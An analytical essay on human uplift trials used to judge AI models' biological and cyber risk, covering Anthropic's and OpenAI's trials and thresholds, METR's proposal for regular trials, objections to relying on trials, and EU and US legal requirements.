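Few developers have published uplift trials of their own. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one. (OpenAI's 2024 trial, which tested GPT-4, evidently didn't count.) Anthropic's system cards describe these tests with human participants:

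| Test | Participants | Comparison | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a bioweapon, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Groups of 8 to 10, up to two days | Basic internet resources | Average score of 63% with the model, 25% without | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk |
| Writing a virology protocol, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 12 PhD-level biologists, 16 hours | Six people with internet only, ten with Claude Opus 4.6, and five runs by an agent | 4.3 critical failures per protocol | Fewer than 1.8 out of 18 |
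| Planning a biological catastrophe, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Ten PhD-level biologists, up to 16 hours | Results from earlier models | No plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | One such plan |
| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease, Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an AI expert, 16 hours | Plant specialists against general microbiologists, all with AI | Graders couldn't reliably tell the two apart | None given |

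In the Opus 4 trial, participants used a version with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out the danger. That was sensible with such small groups. If the ±13 points that Anthropic gives for each average is a standard deviation, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly:

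ln(2.52) ± 1.96 × √((4.3/25)² + (4.3/63)²) = 0.92 ± 0.36

That is a range from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes values well above 2.8.

The upper threshold was badly matched to the test because no model could have reached it. It was five times the control group's average of 25%, which would have required an average score of 125%. A result below that threshold therefore gives little reassurance.

The trial was only one reason for the stronger safeguards. Deloitte's biosecurity staff found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, and an agent using the model scored 0.83 on a long virology task, above the warning level of 0.80. Other results were more reassuring. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and the model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about bioweapons, well short of the threshold of 27. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its "ASL-3"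 protections, which guard against theft of the model and its use for weapons. The company called this "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Claude Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.70, didn't get the same protections, although participants had used an earlier, probably weaker version.

Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, but says it shared the complete assessment with its outside testers. The card also leaves out Deloitte's grading rules and the participants' plans. This secrecy is reasonable, but ordinary readers can't check whether a plan that scored 63% was nearly workable or was well organised but bad.

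### From novices to experts

By 2026, Anthropic was already using safeguards designed to stop people with basic technical training from making known weapons. It calls a model's ability to help such people "CB-1". Another trial with novices probably would not have changed those safeguards, so the harder question was whether a model could help experts develop new weapons, an ability Anthropic calls "CB-2".

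The virology protocol trial for Mythos Preview was mainly relevant to CB-1 because it used a known virus, but its participants were trained biologists. Those with the model wrote significantly better protocols than those with the internet alone. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that conditions varied between some of the groups it compares, and the control group was very small, with only six people.

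Any one of the 18 critical failures would have ruined the whole procedure. If the failures were independent and equally likely, a group averaging 1.8 failures, just enough to reach the threshold, would produce a protocol with no critical failures about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). A group averaging 4.3 would do so less than 1% of the time. The threshold therefore allows for a few participants succeeding even though the average participant may fail. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so a very good biologist may have had a much better chance than 1%.

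Anthropic set the threshold for the catastrophe trial at a single convincing plan, which makes sense when one success could be disastrous. However, the trial had no control group, so if a participant had written such a plan, the graders would have had to judge how much of it was due to the model.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 but called this "a much less clear judgment". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model below the threshold may still provide uplift.

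### The September 2026 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic calls automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging biological risk in models like these. It also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

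The card mentions uplift trials among the methods used, but the human results it reports come from red-teaming and the crop exercise, and none of them includes a control group without AI. In the crop exercise, the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. That suggests AI can make up for missing expertise, but the evidence is weak because there were only three generalist teams and two specialist teams. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it to test that belief.

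Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Participants mostly used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the released model, so the ratings may be slightly too low.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 and kept the expanded safeguards it had applied to Mythos 5. This decision is reasonable without a new trial because the safeguards were already in place. A finding made without a new trial would be a weaker basis for relaxing them.

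### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A user trial could test for this uplift, but OpenAI hasn't waited for one. When it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it applied the High safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice that much. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* reports that the company was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless tasks while it introduced safeguards.

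In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. One way for a model to reach the level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". A user trial can't test that directly, because the definition excludes help from a user.

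### Novice or expert uplift

Novices are worth testing because they far outnumber experts, and because stopping a new group of people from acquiring a dangerous ability is easier to justify than restricting experts who already have it. But experts ask better questions and notice more mistakes, so they may benefit from a new model before novices do, and a developer that tests only novices could learn of a danger late. Past attackers weren't all novices either. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a US Army biodefence researcher.

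The size of the uplift doesn't determine whether novices or experts matter more. Suppose 1,000 novices and two experts attempt an attack, and AI raises each novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 and each expert's from 2% to 4%.

Novices: 1,000 × 0.00004 = 0.04 additional successes

Experts: 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 additional successes

In an invented example, the risk ratio is 5 for novices and only 2 for experts, yet the added danger is the same for both groups. Nobody knows the real numbers. Trials can estimate how much AI changes people's chances of succeeding, but not how many people will try.

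The evidence on whether experts or novices gain more from AI is also mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of 50 experts and 50 students, AI raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In RAND's hacking trial, novices seemed to gain more.

A developer without strong safeguards should probably test novices first, because the results help determine whether it needs them. Once those safeguards are in place, expert trials are more useful. They are also harder to run, partly because, as METR points out, expert teams are difficult to recruit. Having each expert do matched tasks with and without AI would help account for the large differences between experts.

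### METR's proposal for regular trials

In a February 2026 post about the laboratory trial, METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each with several models. Developers would continue to use benchmarks for every release, and the trials would test whether those benchmarks still predict what people can do.

Suppose a trial in January finds that a model scoring 40% on a benchmark raises novices' completion rate by two percentage points, while one scoring 60% raises it by eight. If a new model scores 50% in March, its developer might expect it to raise the rate by about five points. A model that scored 85% would be far above the tested range, so the January trial would be a poor guide to its effect, and the developer would need stronger safeguards or a new trial.

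Even within the range, two models are a weak basis for a prediction. In the ChatBench study, the gap between two models was much smaller when people used them than when the models worked alone. METR says adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants, because most costs are fixed. That is true if every participant can use all the models, as in the laboratory trial, but such a trial measures the models' combined effect. Researchers need separate groups to measure each model's effect.

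The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A benchmark can be rerun on new models, but models now beat many benchmarks within months, so the yearly costs of trials and benchmarks are more similar than they first appear. METR considers skilled staff the main obstacle, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

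A trial large enough to give a clear answer may cost more than this. The laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that price, a trial with about 880 people, enough to reliably detect a doubling of the odds, would cost about $11 million. The true cost would be lower, because fixed costs don't grow with the number of participants, but probably well above $1.9 million.

The proposal depends on a release being meaningfully reversible. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can still tighten the safeguards after a later trial reveals a danger, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the model. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. METR also excludes cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far away. It wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think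 about which results would make them switch the safeguards on.

### Objections to relying on trials

Trials often finish too late to inform a release decision. SecureBio had pre-release access to GPT-5.5 for about a week, while participants in the laboratory trial worked for eight weeks. Developers can start sooner by testing an earlier version of the model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. Anthropic then used automated tests to check that the earlier version's dangerous abilities were comparable to the released model's. METR's regular trials would help when a release can be reversed. Neither solution is fully satisfactory for a model that anyone can download, so the developer should delay the release if the trial's result could change its decision.

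A trial's average can also hide a rare, highly capable attacker. If one person in 100 could succeed with the model, a trial with 12 participants has an 11% chance of including such a person, and one with 77 has a 54% chance. Researchers can recruit very capable people, report the best results as well as the average, and set a threshold for a single success, as Anthropic did. But a small trial with no success is weak evidence that nobody could succeed.

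Participants may use the model badly, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be with skilled users. To address this, researchers can train participants and give the same task to an agent. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the agent's protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists' 4.3. This suggests that poor use of the model wasn't the main reason for the biologists' failures, but the evidence is limited because there were only five agent runs. Trials can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice, for example by giving participants equipment that a real attacker would struggle to buy.

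The most serious objection is that some AI agents no longer need a skilled user. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests in which recent models, with safeguards disabled, broke into a realistic practice network on their own. If an agent can do all the work, a trial that finds little difference between novices and experts isn't reassuring, because both may succeed. Safety decisions about hacking should now rest mainly on tests of the model alone.

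User trials are still useful for narrower questions about hacking, such as whether a beginner can get past the safeguards or whether AI helps defenders respond in time. They remain more important in biology, where someone has to do the laboratory work, but they could become less important there too if automated laboratories take over more of that work.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document that testing. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It suggests methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, but doesn't require uplift studies for every model.

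California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to largely follow California's approach and doesn't appear to require user trials either.

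Developers have written separate documents to show how they meet these rules. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. OpenAI's document covers the legal requirements, and the company still uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

A developer could therefore comply with all three laws without a user trial if its other tests were adequate. This may become harder to argue in the EU, because if every leading model beats the experts on a benchmark, a regulator could reasonably question whether it is still a state-of-the-art test of what people can do with the model.
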